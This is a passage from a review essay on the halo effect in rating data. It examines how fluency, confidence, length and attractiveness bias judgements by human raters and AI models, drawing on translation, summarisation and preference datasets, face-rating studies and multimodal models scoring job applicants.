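An asterisk marks a weight that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Vocabulary and spelling each affected the marks for seven of the eight other qualities. Punctuation affected four, with weights of only .10 to .12. For three qualities (communicative effect and the two grammar scales), the experts' mark for the quality itself had no significant weight. The trainees' marks for correct grammar correlated at .50 with the experts', but most of that correlation came from other features of the stories, so a pupil's grammar mark reflected her spelling more than her grammar.

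Halo accounts for only part of these weights. The previous section showed that errors in expert marks can create an apparent halo where none exists, and that could have happened here. The reliability of the experts' marks (roughly, the share of their variation that isn't error) ranged from .78 to .94. Suppose two qualities truly correlate at .7, the experts' marks for them have reliabilities of .8 and .9, and a trainee with no halo gives marks for the first quality that correlate at .50 with the experts'. The regression would then give the first quality a weight of about .43 and the second, which had no influence, a weight of about .11. Expert error alone could therefore produce the smallest weights in the table, but it is unlikely to explain why spelling counted for nearly three times as much as grammar in marks for grammar.

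Unclear boundaries between the scales may explain some of the larger weights. One pupil wrote "sayed" for "said", which a trainee could call a spelling error or a grammar error. The vocabulary scale gives higher marks for words that let the writer elaborate the text, so it overlaps with level of detail. Poor spelling can also make a story harder to understand. The weights of vocabulary and spelling on punctuation, .20 and .13, are probably the clearest cases of a halo effect, because neither quality has much to do with punctuation.

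The procedure may also have encouraged halo, since the trainees gave each story an overall mark before they marked the nine qualities. Trüb and colleagues found no sign of halo in the experts' marks, but they used a Rasch analysis, which can miss a halo that both experts share.

Experiments that altered the texts support the main finding. Trüb and colleagues describe one by Jansen and colleagues (2021), who gave teachers versions of the same essays with good or poor spelling. Spelling changed the marks for five other criteria, including how well arguments were supported, but not the mark for the introduction and conclusion. In another, by Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), raters gave high content marks to a well-spelt text that didn't address the required content, even though they had a rubric. These experiments used only a few texts, whereas the trainees marked a representative sample of real ones.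 Together, the experiments and the trainees' marks are good evidence that visible features of language change marks for other qualities, at least among inexperienced markers. The size of the effect could be quite different when trained raters judge an AI system's much cleaner prose.

### Correlations in translation data

Many AI datasets store several scores for each item but have no expert reference other than the raters, so we have to ask how much of each correlation between scores could be true halo.

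Evaluators of machine translation have long rated adequacy (or accuracy, whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original) separately from fluency. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared these two scales with rankings of rival translations across eight language pairs. Raters agreed more with one another, and with their own earlier judgements, when they ranked translations than when they scored them. But a ranking, like a preference label, doesn't show whether one quality influenced the judgement of the other.

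*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) analysed human ratings of translations in two collections, MTMQM and RLTC. Accuracy and fluency correlated at .392 across all of MTMQM and at −.085 across all of RLTC. In both collections, the correlation was negative among translations of the same source segment, usually a sentence. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when we combine the groups. Translations of easy sentences tend to be both more accurate and more fluent than translations of hard ones. For any one sentence, though, a translator often has to choose between staying close to the original and sounding natural.

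The .392 correlation could therefore be entirely true halo that comes from the difficulty of the sentences. A rater's general impression should also raise the correlation within each sentence, but there it stayed negative. General impressions may still have made the trade-off look weaker in the ratings than it really is, though not enough to hide it.

### Correlations in SummEval

*SummEval* (2020) contains machine-written news summaries with human scores. Each judge read the article and then scored several summaries from 1 to 5 on relevance (whether it selects the important content), consistency (whether its facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and coherence (how well the sentences fit together). Because the same person gave all four scores, their impression of a summary could affect each score.

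*WIDAR* (2022) reports the correlations as Kendall's tau, which compares how often two scores put a pair of summaries in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders. Tau was .53 for coherence and relevance, .38 for consistency and fluency, and between .23 and .27 for the other four pairs of qualities. *WIDAR* attributes the correlation between coherence and relevance to repetition within a summary, which may lower both scores. If so, much of the .53 is true halo, or at least an overlap in the definitions.

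Differences in how good the summarisers are can also produce true halo. *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (2022) found a large gap in average coherence scores between the best and worst summarisers. Mixing strong and weak systems raises the correlations between ratings of different qualities, even if every judge marks each quality independently.

The correlation of .38 between consistency and fluency depends mostly on a small set of poor summaries. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 89% of the human scores for consistency and 88% of those for fluency were 5. Suppose we divide the scores into 5 and below 5. If the two qualities were unrelated, about 1.3% of summaries would score below 5 on both, and a correlation of .38 would raise this to about 5%. Some of these summaries may contain sentences so broken that they also misstate the facts,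 and others may be accurate summaries that a judge marked down for consistency because they read badly. Someone could check them against the articles to find out which kind is more common, but we can't tell from the correlation alone, and true halo could account for all of it.

This becomes a problem when researchers use the human scores as a standard. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether an AI judge lets one dimension affect another, and tests it on SummEval. The paper acknowledges that dependence between dimensions in the human scores may explain a difference between the judge's correlations and the human ones.

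### Correlations in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for training reward models. About 1,000 raters scored answers from AI assistants for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. The final dataset has 21,362 answers. Helpfulness correlated at .943 with correctness, .498 with coherence, .181 with complexity and .060 with verbosity.

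The correlation of .943 between helpfulness and correctness is so high that the two scales hardly measure different things. Most of it could be true halo, because a wrong answer seldom helps anyone, but the agreement between raters suggests that some of it isn't. On both scales, two raters agreed at about .79 on a version of Cohen's kappa that works much like a measure of reliability. If single ratings have a reliability of .79, the averages of three raters have a reliability of about .92. Even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, two such averages with independent errors would correlate at no more than about .92. The published correlation is higher, so the errors were probably linked, with raters who overrated an answer's correctness tending to overrate its helpfulness too.

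Even if each rater's errors were identical on the two scales, this shared error would add only about .08 to the correlation, leaving at least .86 for judgements on which the raters agreed. The shared error also needn't be a halo effect, since someone who wrongly believes that an answer contains a mistake has good reason to call it less helpful. The source of the .86 is a much larger uncertainty. It could reflect a real connection between correctness and helpfulness, or an impression that all the raters shared, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

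In the original *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, correctness and helpfulness correlated at .85. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose in the second dataset because newer models nearly always write coherently, so factual accuracy matters more to how helpful an answer is. They may be right, but the rating procedure also changed. The first dataset had one rater per answer, while the second used at least three and dropped about half of all annotations, partly because raters disagreed. If the part of the ratings that raters agree on were identical for the two qualities, going from one rater to three would by itself raise the correlation from about .85 to .94. The close match with the second dataset's figure is probably a coincidence, since the datasets differ in many other ways, but it means the rise isn't good evidence of a change in what raters value.

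The correlation for coherence fell instead, from .63 to .50. Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation to correlate with other ratings. The very low correlation for verbosity doesn't show that the raters were free of the halo effect either. Verbosity describes an answer without praising it, so a rater with a good general impression of an answer has no reason to give it a higher verbosity score.

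### From one answer to other tasks

People also use a model's answer to judge how well it can do other tasks. If a model explains a theorem well, a user may expect it to be good at arithmetic. This resembles the weak form of the halo effect, in which people use an impression to fill in what they don't know, but here they are judging the model's ability at another task.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples of people generalising from what a model got right or wrong to where else it might succeed, across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large sets of test questions for language models. The inferences were regular enough to predict with a computer model. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable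 ones on the questions people chose to give them.

A model that is better on a test as a whole can still leave a user with a lower score if he trusts it with too many questions that it can't answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so it makes sense to use a model only where it is right at least 90% of the time. A strong model impresses a user so much that he gives it 50 questions, and it gets 42 right, which leaves him with 42 − 72 = −30 points. He trusts a weaker model with only 10 questions, and it gets 9 right, which leaves him with 0.

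Inferring one ability from another is not always a bias. A person who can prove theorems can usually do arithmetic, so someone whose experience is mostly with people makes a reasonable first guess in expecting the same of a model. Unlike a rating of helpfulness, this guess has a clear test, which is to give the model arithmetic problems and count its mistakes.

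## Confidence, length and polish taken for accuracy

A rater can tell at once that a paragraph about Marie Curie is smooth and confident, but he has to look up when she won her physics prize. Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite research by Alter and Oppenheimer on how ease of reading shapes people's impressions of a message's quality, whatever its substance. They also draw on the lens model of judgement, in which people use cues they can observe to infer a quality they can't observe directly. Hosking and colleagues expect paid raters to rely on such cues even more, because raters look for ways to make the task easier.

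Relying on a cue such as confident wording can be sensible. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and writes "I am sure" in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Answers with the phrase are then right 75% of the time and answers without it 33% of the time, so a reader who can't check them should trust the answers with the phrase more. If the developer then instructs the model to write "I am sure" in every answer, only 60% of answers with the phrase are right, and a reader who still expects 75% overestimates their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Similarly, length and polished layout are evidence of accuracy only if accurate answers are long or well laid out more often than inaccurate ones.

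### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested two of these cues in a second experiment. They used the same kinds of request and the same four models as in their first, and added Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. For some requests they added an instruction, hidden from the raters, to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously and uncertainly, or in complex technical language, or as if talking to a child. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the resulting 1,500 outputs, a second scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output was.

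The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models really made, so the three researchers marked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves, as an expert reference. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each error.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, researchers | Misrepresents the request, crowd | Misrepresents the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
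| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The crowdworkers marked factual errors less often in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, but the researchers found errors more often in the assertive answers. The crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. They also marked fewer errors in outputs that the third group had rated as more assertive, whether or not a hidden instruction had produced the tone.

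The researchers' percentages come from small samples and are consistent with 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The growth in the gap between crowd and researchers is more important. It is about 17 percentage points, with a standard error that I roughly calculate from those counts as 8 points.

 

Hosking and colleagues concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The table also leaves out refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious answers and 3.5% of those written without an instruction, though they report that including refusals doesn't significantly change the conclusions. A bigger weakness is that the instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version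 of Command replied that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin. The errors in assertive answers may simply have been of a kind that is harder to spot.

Contrary to what Hosking and colleagues expected, crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and their rate was slightly closer to the researchers' for the complex answers. They did overlook repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of complex answers and 10.5% of assertive ones, while the crowdworkers found it in 3.2% and 1.2%.

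Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity at 0.53. Confident wording may raise the quality score, or raters may see more confidence in answers they already think are good. The 0.68 is still harder to interpret because the third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. A rater has good reason to call a better answer more persuasive, whatever its tone.

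Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive than the other models' answers of the same quality, while those from the larger version of Command sounded less assertive. Hosking and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. Cohere had also tuned Command on human preference scores, but with a different method. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. It does suggest that an answer can score well without sounding especially assertive.

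### The same answer in different words

A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o. They had each model explain its answers in nine ways, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The 179 participants each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Most had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they answered GPT-3.5's multiple-choice questions themselves after reading its explanations, they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model.

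For all three models, people's estimates rose with each step in the certainty of the wording. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who says "I am sure" is usually more likely to be right, and the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had assigned the phrases regardless of how likely the model's answers were to be correct.

To test whether informative wording helps, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability the model gave its answer. These estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy than those of an earlier group who had read the models' default explanations, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better. With the default explanations, a right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50%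 for guessing and 75 to 78% for the models' internal confidence. The improvement with matched wording comes from selecting among existing responses, so an experiment in which users see only matched wording would be stronger evidence.

Length raised people's estimates too. They trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement of certainty. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. This is better evidence of a bias than the result for tone, because longer explanations gave readers more to evaluate but raised their confidence without improving their judgement.

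### Short answers, bad grammar and false facts

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) tested whether people notice plain factual errors. They asked GPT-4 to answer 40 general questions well and then with deliberate flaws, and edited answers that lacked the intended flaws. Some versions contained factual errors, some imitated an English learner's spelling or grammar, and every version was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Raters compared two answers to the same question and chose the better one or called a tie. The crowd raters were 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who made 5,280 comparisons. The expert raters were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who attended two tutorials and made 200 comparisons.

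Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, a side rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The full-length correct answers scored 1091 with the crowd and 1162 with the experts. The next table shows how many points lower than this the answers with each flaw scored.

| Flaw | Points lost, crowd | Points lost, experts |
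|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Spelling errors | 50 | 24 |
| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 |
| Half the length, no errors | 121 | 133 |

The crowd penalised brevity nearly twice as heavily as several major errors. At those ratings, a full-length answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time. The crowd's ratings for major errors and bad grammar differ by only 10 points, which is too little to mean much. The experts penalised major errors most, and at their ratings the short correct answer would win about 69% of the time. Each version of the answers appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so the smaller differences in their ratings are unreliable.

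One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters hardly needed to look anything up to spot major errors like these, so the effort of checking can't explain why they passed over them. Perhaps many workers skimmed, even though the interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. Random clicking would have shrunk every penalty, but the crowd penalised short answers almost as much as the experts did. Skimming is consistent with this because workers could still see which answer was longer.

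A shorter answer may also deserve a lower rating because it contains less. Wu and Aji therefore ran further comparisons in which raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, the crowd rated full-length answers with several major errors above short correct ones (1030 to 963), while experts rated the short correct answers higher (1040 to 963). A reasonable taste for detail doesn't easily explain the crowd's ratings, since leaving things out doesn't make an answer false. However, inattentive workers may have given the same verdict on all three questions.

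### What users' preferences reward

Overall preferences are harder to interpret, because users may want a longer answer for its own sake. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. They used GPT-4-Turbo to rate the answers on most of 29 properties, such as friendliness, clarity and number of errors, and measured length by word count. They then estimated how often an answer would win if it were better than its rival on one property and equal on the rest.

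An answer with fewer severe errors would win 62.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor ones. The last figure is about what we would expect if users ignored minor errors. In conversation, general-knowledge questions and requests for advice, length was among the three most preferred properties, and admitting a limitation was among the three least preferred.

These figures probably understate how much users care about errors they notice. The researchers agreed with only 85.1% of the errors that GPT-4-Turbo reported, and random mistakes in identifying errors would pull the estimates towards 50%. Many users also couldn't have recognised a moderate error, because they didn't know the answer themselves. Where an answer admits a limitation by stating that the model can't help, it often doesn't help, and users can reasonably prefer one that does. The analysis tries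 to hold relevance and similar qualities equal, but it can do so only as well as GPT-4-Turbo measured them.

Chen and colleagues found a similar preference for length in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same request and adjusted for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, the largest increase for any feature they measured. Similarity to the request raised the score by 3.69 points and lists and headings raised it by 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. In later turns, where people compared two answers from the same model, longer answers still scored 1.84 points higher.

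Participants also gave longer answers slightly higher marks for being "factual and informative". Those are two different qualities, and a longer answer may well be more informative. Half the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, so many of the longer ones probably did say more. Chen and colleagues found strong evidence of a preference for longer answers, but they didn't check whether any of the answers were true, so their study doesn't show whether length misled anyone about the facts.

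Part of the preference for longer answers looks like taste. In written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and 7% for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

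### Where polish made little difference

Newer studies give a more mixed picture. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, 20 language-technology researchers preferred model-polished passages by 0.38 standard deviations for clarity but by only 0.10 for trustworthiness, which fell just short of statistical significance. Even that small preference may partly reflect clarity, because the definition of trustworthiness included presenting arguments clearly. The study was a small pilot, and experts reading about their own subject may be harder to impress than crowdworkers.

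*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment on warmth and personalisation in a chat assistant. Neither the length nor the readability of the assistant's answers predicted how much they persuaded participants. But personalisation made the answers 21 words longer, and both personalisation and warmth made them easier to read. The analysis can't separate the effects of length and readability from those of personalisation and warmth, so the result is only weak evidence against an effect of length.

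*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested labels that showed a chatbot's confidence or sources beside each answer. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.79 with sources alone and 3.66 with a confidence percentage, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the effects of the labels largely disappeared, and correctness mattered most. We would expect this if people rely on presentation when they don't know the answer themselves.

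Polish can also reduce trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that participants who said they judged posts by whether they sounded like AI gave AI-altered posts lower marks for trustworthiness, while those who said they did not gave them slightly higher marks. When asked what had guided their judgements of trustworthiness and transparency, 79% of participants named writing style and 61% formatting, but only 26% length. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that length can affect people more than they realise, although judging a LinkedIn post is a different task from judging an answer to a question.

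### Preference is not a judgement of truth

Whether rewarding style is a bias depends partly on what the rater was asked. If raters are choosing the answer they would rather receive, a clear layout is a good reason to prefer one, because headings help readers find what they need and a table of dates may even make a wrong date easier to catch. If they are judging whether an answer is true, layout should count only as far as it predicts accuracy. A preference label doesn't record which question the rater had in mind, so some leaderboards adjust their rankings statistically for style. AI judges also respond to style, which raises the same problem.

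Even legitimate preferences may not match what helps the reader. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), human advice got higher ratings for effectiveness and clarity when a language model had rewritten it, but the rewriting also tended to make it longer. The ratings don't measure whether people who followed the advice would have been better off. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's answer was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete explanation was associated with better understanding even after adjusting for length. Harder questions may have led to both longer answers and more confusion, so the study doesn't show that students would have learned more from shorter answers.

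## Faces, first impressions and the datasets that record them

People who rate a stranger's intelligence from a photograph can't look up the facts, as they could to check an AI system's answer, so they rely entirely on a first impression. They tend to credit good-looking people with other good qualities, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect.

### What people infer from good looks

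In 1972, Dion, Berscheid and Walster showed university students yearbook photographs of people whom other judges had already classed as attractive, average-looking or unattractive. The students rated each person on personality traits that together formed an index of social desirability. They rated the attractive people's personalities as more desirable and expected them to do better in life. The results were the same whether students judged their own sex or the opposite sex.

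People usually summarise that study as "what is beautiful is good". Eagly and colleagues (1991) reviewed the experiments that followed and thought this too sweeping. The average effect was moderate, which in psychology generally means around half a standard deviation, and it varied a lot between studies. Good looks improved judgements of social competence the most, and improved judgements of intellectual competence, adjustment and potency (roughly, forcefulness) less. They made almost no difference to judgements of integrity or concern for others.

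This halo could be partly accurate, since attractive people might really differ from others. Feingold (1992), in *Good-Looking People Are Not What We Think*, compared the stereotype with measurements of real people. His evidence on the stereotype came from 30 North American studies, which he divided into 78 comparisons with 4,727 participants. Participants thought attractive people were more sociable, dominant, sexually warm, mentally healthy, intelligent and socially skilled. When these traits were measured, the relationships between attractiveness and both personality and mental ability were "generally trivial", but good-looking people were more popular and socially skilled, and less lonely and socially anxious.

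The halo for intelligence is therefore mostly illusory, while some of the halo for social skill is accurate. Langlois and colleagues (2000) saw more truth in the stereotype, and concluded that attractive people show more positive traits as well as being judged more kindly. The stereotype may also cause some of the behaviour that seems to confirm it. Feingold describes an experiment by Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid in which male students talked by telephone to women they had never met, after seeing a false photograph of an attractive or an unattractive woman. The men who thought their partner was attractive were more responsive to her, and the women responded more warmly in return. This effect was observed in a single conversation, so it doesn't show that such treatment changes anyone's personality.

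Looks can also affect marks for work that raters have in front of them. Hill (1974) summarises an experiment by Landy and Sigall, who asked male students to evaluate an essay accompanied by a photograph of its supposed author, either an attractive or an unattractive woman. The students rated the essay higher when the woman was attractive. True halo can't explain this result, because the writing stayed the same when the photograph changed. All the raters were men and all the supposed authors were women, so the experiment doesn't show whether women would mark the same way or whether a man's photograph would matter as much.

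### The same people with and without a beauty filter

Most older studies compared attractive people with different, less attractive people, usually in small numbers. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, compared photographs of each person with and without a beauty filter. They used photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions from two research collections, balanced by sex and by either ethnicity or age group. The filter, from a popular selfie app, smooths the skin and reshapes features such as the eyes, nose, chin and lips.

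The 2,748 raters each saw ten faces, five of them filtered, and never saw the same person twice. The researchers didn't mention the filter. Raters judged each face on first impression, using seven-point scales for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability, happiness, femininity and unusualness. Nearly every photograph got at least 25 sets of ratings, and the researchers used the median as its score.

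The filter raised the average attractiveness score from 3.57 to 5.01, increasing the score for 96.1% of the people and lowering it for none. Scores for the other four traits also rose. Gulati and colleagues fitted a straight line between attractiveness and each trait, once for the original photographs and once for the filtered ones. Because each line passes through the point given by the average attractiveness score and the average trait score, we can work out the average gain in each trait to within about 0.05 points.

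| Trait | Average gain from the filter, in points | Rise per point of attractiveness, original photographs | Rise per point of attractiveness, filtered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Sociability | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Intelligence | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The order resembles the one that Eagly and colleagues found, with sociability well ahead of intelligence and trustworthiness last. Half a point for intelligence may look small on a seven-point scale, but different people's scores for intelligence were close together, with a standard deviation that the published figures put at about 0.48. If those scores were roughly normal, the filter moved an average person to about the 83rd percentile of the unfiltered group. (We can't compare this directly with the half a standard deviation in the older experiments, because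 medians of 25 or more raters vary much less than single ratings do.)

The table also helps with the problem of true halo. Among the original photographs, people rated one point higher for attractiveness were rated 0.30 points higher for intelligence on average. Raters might have been picking up real differences in intelligence that somehow show in the face. But the filter can't change anyone's intelligence, and it raised intelligence scores by about 0.32 for each point of attractiveness it added. Looks alone could therefore account for the whole relationship in the ratings. The comparison is rough, because random error in the attractiveness scores makes the 0.30 too low, and the filter changes more than attractiveness. For instance, it removes wrinkles, and raters may judge intelligence partly by apparent age. The problem is worse for happiness, because a filter that reshapes the lips and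 eyes may make a neutral face look slightly more cheerful.

Attractiveness explained 33% of the variation in intelligence scores among the original photographs, but under 4% among the filtered ones. Gulati and colleagues think the effect saturates, so beyond a certain point extra attractiveness adds little to perceived intelligence or trustworthiness. In support of this, they found no significant gain in either trait for the 79 people who already scored 5 or more for attractiveness, although this group was much smaller and its members had less room to become more attractive.

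They suggest that filters could therefore reduce the halo effect. I doubt this would help much in practice. If everyone used the filter, differences in looks would affect judgements of intelligence less, but would affect judgements of sociability about as much as before. If only some people used it, only they would gain the half point.

### Differences between men and women

The filter raised women's attractiveness scores by 1.53 points on average and men's by 1.34. Women also gained more than men in perceived happiness and sociability. Men gained more in perceived intelligence, but the median intelligence scores of men and women didn't differ significantly, with or without the filter.

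Gulati and colleagues found a clearer gap when they analysed the individual ratings. Both men and women rated women as more attractive than men but less intelligent, especially in the filtered photographs. The second analysis adjusts for attractiveness, which helps reconcile the two results. Women's higher attractiveness scores should have raised their intelligence scores too. If women only scored the same as men, they were being rated as less intelligent than equally attractive men.

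The article also concludes that men see women as less intelligent after filtering than before. This conclusion is much less secure, because the researchers estimated separate scales for the original and filtered photographs in this analysis, and they warn elsewhere against comparing photographs across the two scales.

Ethnicity made no clear difference to how people scored on any of the traits. But 83% of the raters were white and most lived in Britain or the United States, so the study is weak evidence of how raters elsewhere would judge the same faces.

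### What face datasets record

The study also produced a dataset, which contains every individual rating as well as the median and the mean. The group's average score for intelligence was 4.25 in the original photographs and 4.71 in the filtered ones. If one man received those two scores, both could accurately record what raters thought, but they couldn't both be correct measures of his intelligence. The numbers in a dataset of impressions are facts about the raters, and they become misleading when a developer uses the column headed "intelligence" to train a system that assesses people.

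CelebA, which Liu and colleagues released in 2015, makes it easy to mistake an opinion about a face for a fact. It contains over 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels from a professional labelling company. "Attractive" is recorded in the same format as "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat", and users can't tell how many people judged each picture or whether they disagreed. A classifier that matches 80% of the "attractive" labels has learned the taste of some unknown annotators fairly well, but the result looks the same as 80% accuracy on "eyeglasses".

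None of CelebA's 40 labels describes a character trait, so the dataset can't show whether the annotators also thought the attractive celebrities were clever or kind. The "attractive" label tends to appear with "young" and "heavy makeup", and is more common for women than for men, but that may only reflect the annotators' taste. The halo effect could still have influenced labels that require some judgement, such as "big nose" or "chubby", if annotators hesitated to apply them to faces they liked.

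SCUT-FBP5500, from South China University of Technology, is more explicit about what it measures. Sixty young volunteers scored the beauty of 5,500 faces from 1 to 5, and the dataset includes their individual scores as well as the average, so a developer can see where the volunteers disagreed or predict the spread of scores instead of a single number. The volunteers rated only beauty, so this dataset can't show correlations with other traits either. Any halo effect would arise later, if someone used a predicted beauty score to decide something else.

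The ChaLearn First Impressions dataset comes closest to the judgements employers make. It contains 10,000 YouTube clips, averaging 15 seconds, of people talking to a camera. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared two clips at a time and chose, for example, which person seemed more friendly, which seemed more organised and which they would rather invite to a job interview. The organisers then used a statistical model to turn these choices into a score for each clip on five personality traits and on the interview question. They accurately call the result "apparent personality". But choices about who seemed more organised in a short clip are recorded as a "conscientiousness" score, which someone who downloads the file could easily mistake for the result of a personality test.

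One worker answered all the questions about a pair of clips, so a general liking for one speaker could have raised every score. The original questions didn't cover attractiveness, but Jacques Junior and colleagues (2021) added it later in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*. They found that the workers' choices were related to how attractive the speakers looked, as well as to their apparent sex, age and ethnicity, and that turning the choices into scores can magnify such biases. The speakers were different people saying different things, so these findings are correlations and may include some true halo, especially for traits such as friendliness. A filter experiment like the one above would separate true halo from bias.

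### Models that judge faces

Multimodal language models take images as well as text. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, showed the same 924 photographs to seven such models, all fairly small and openly available. They asked the models to choose between two descriptions of the person pictured, such as "confident" or "insecure", and varied the order of the options because order can affect the choice. The licences of the photograph collections ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4.

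For 33 pairs of traits, one description was clearly more flattering than the other. On average, the filter made a statistically significant difference to a model's choices for 92.6% of these pairs, according to the results section (the abstract gives 94.8%). The difference nearly always favoured the filtered face, and for five of the seven models it always did.

That percentage is the share of pairs for which the researchers could detect a difference, not the size of the difference. With 462 people and 12 answers per photograph, they could detect quite small differences. A model that called 70% of the original faces confident and 80% of the filtered ones would count the same as a model that went from 10% to 90%. The researchers also chose many of the traits because a computer measure placed them close to words such as "beautiful" and "ugly", so the figure would probably be lower for a random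 selection of traits. Since the models couldn't answer "I can't tell", the test doesn't measure how often they would volunteer an opinion about a stranger's character.

The models also answered differently for men's and women's faces. When they had to choose between two jobs with opposite gender stereotypes, the sex of the face made a significant difference for 93.2% of the job pairs, always in the direction of the stereotype. In five of the seven models, differences between the sexes were larger for the filtered photographs, much as they had been for several traits among human raters.

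### Photographs in job applications

In a real application, a model would have other information about the person. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded by Context*, gave language models a job description for a user-interface designer, software developer or regulatory specialist, along with a mediocre or weak CV, and asked them to rate the applicant's competence on ten questions. They then added an irrelevant short text about a hobby or a photograph like those on social media, and measured how much the total of the ten ratings changed.

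They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with both text and photographs, so the two can be compared fairly. Averaged over all the hobbies, text raised GPT-4o's total by 0.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.06. Averaged over all the settings, photographs raised them by 0.74 and 1.46. The largest increases came from LLaVA-OneVision 72B, whose total rose by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, depending on the setting. That is only about half a point on each of the ten questions, but it could decide between two mediocre applicants. One version of InternVL2.5 scored applicants slightly lower with every type of photograph. All these models are at least a year and a half old, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current system would do.

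Kim and colleagues deliberately made all the faces good-looking and kept each face the same while changing the setting, so they did not test the effect of attractiveness. With GPT-4o, a photograph of the applicant in an office raised the total by 1.93 points, while one of the applicant cooking lowered it by 0.24. The difference of about 2.2 points comes from the setting. LLaVA-OneVision 72B gave applicants at least three extra points whatever they were doing, and the reason is less clear. The model may have responded to the good looks or to the presence of any photograph. Testing plain faces as well would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

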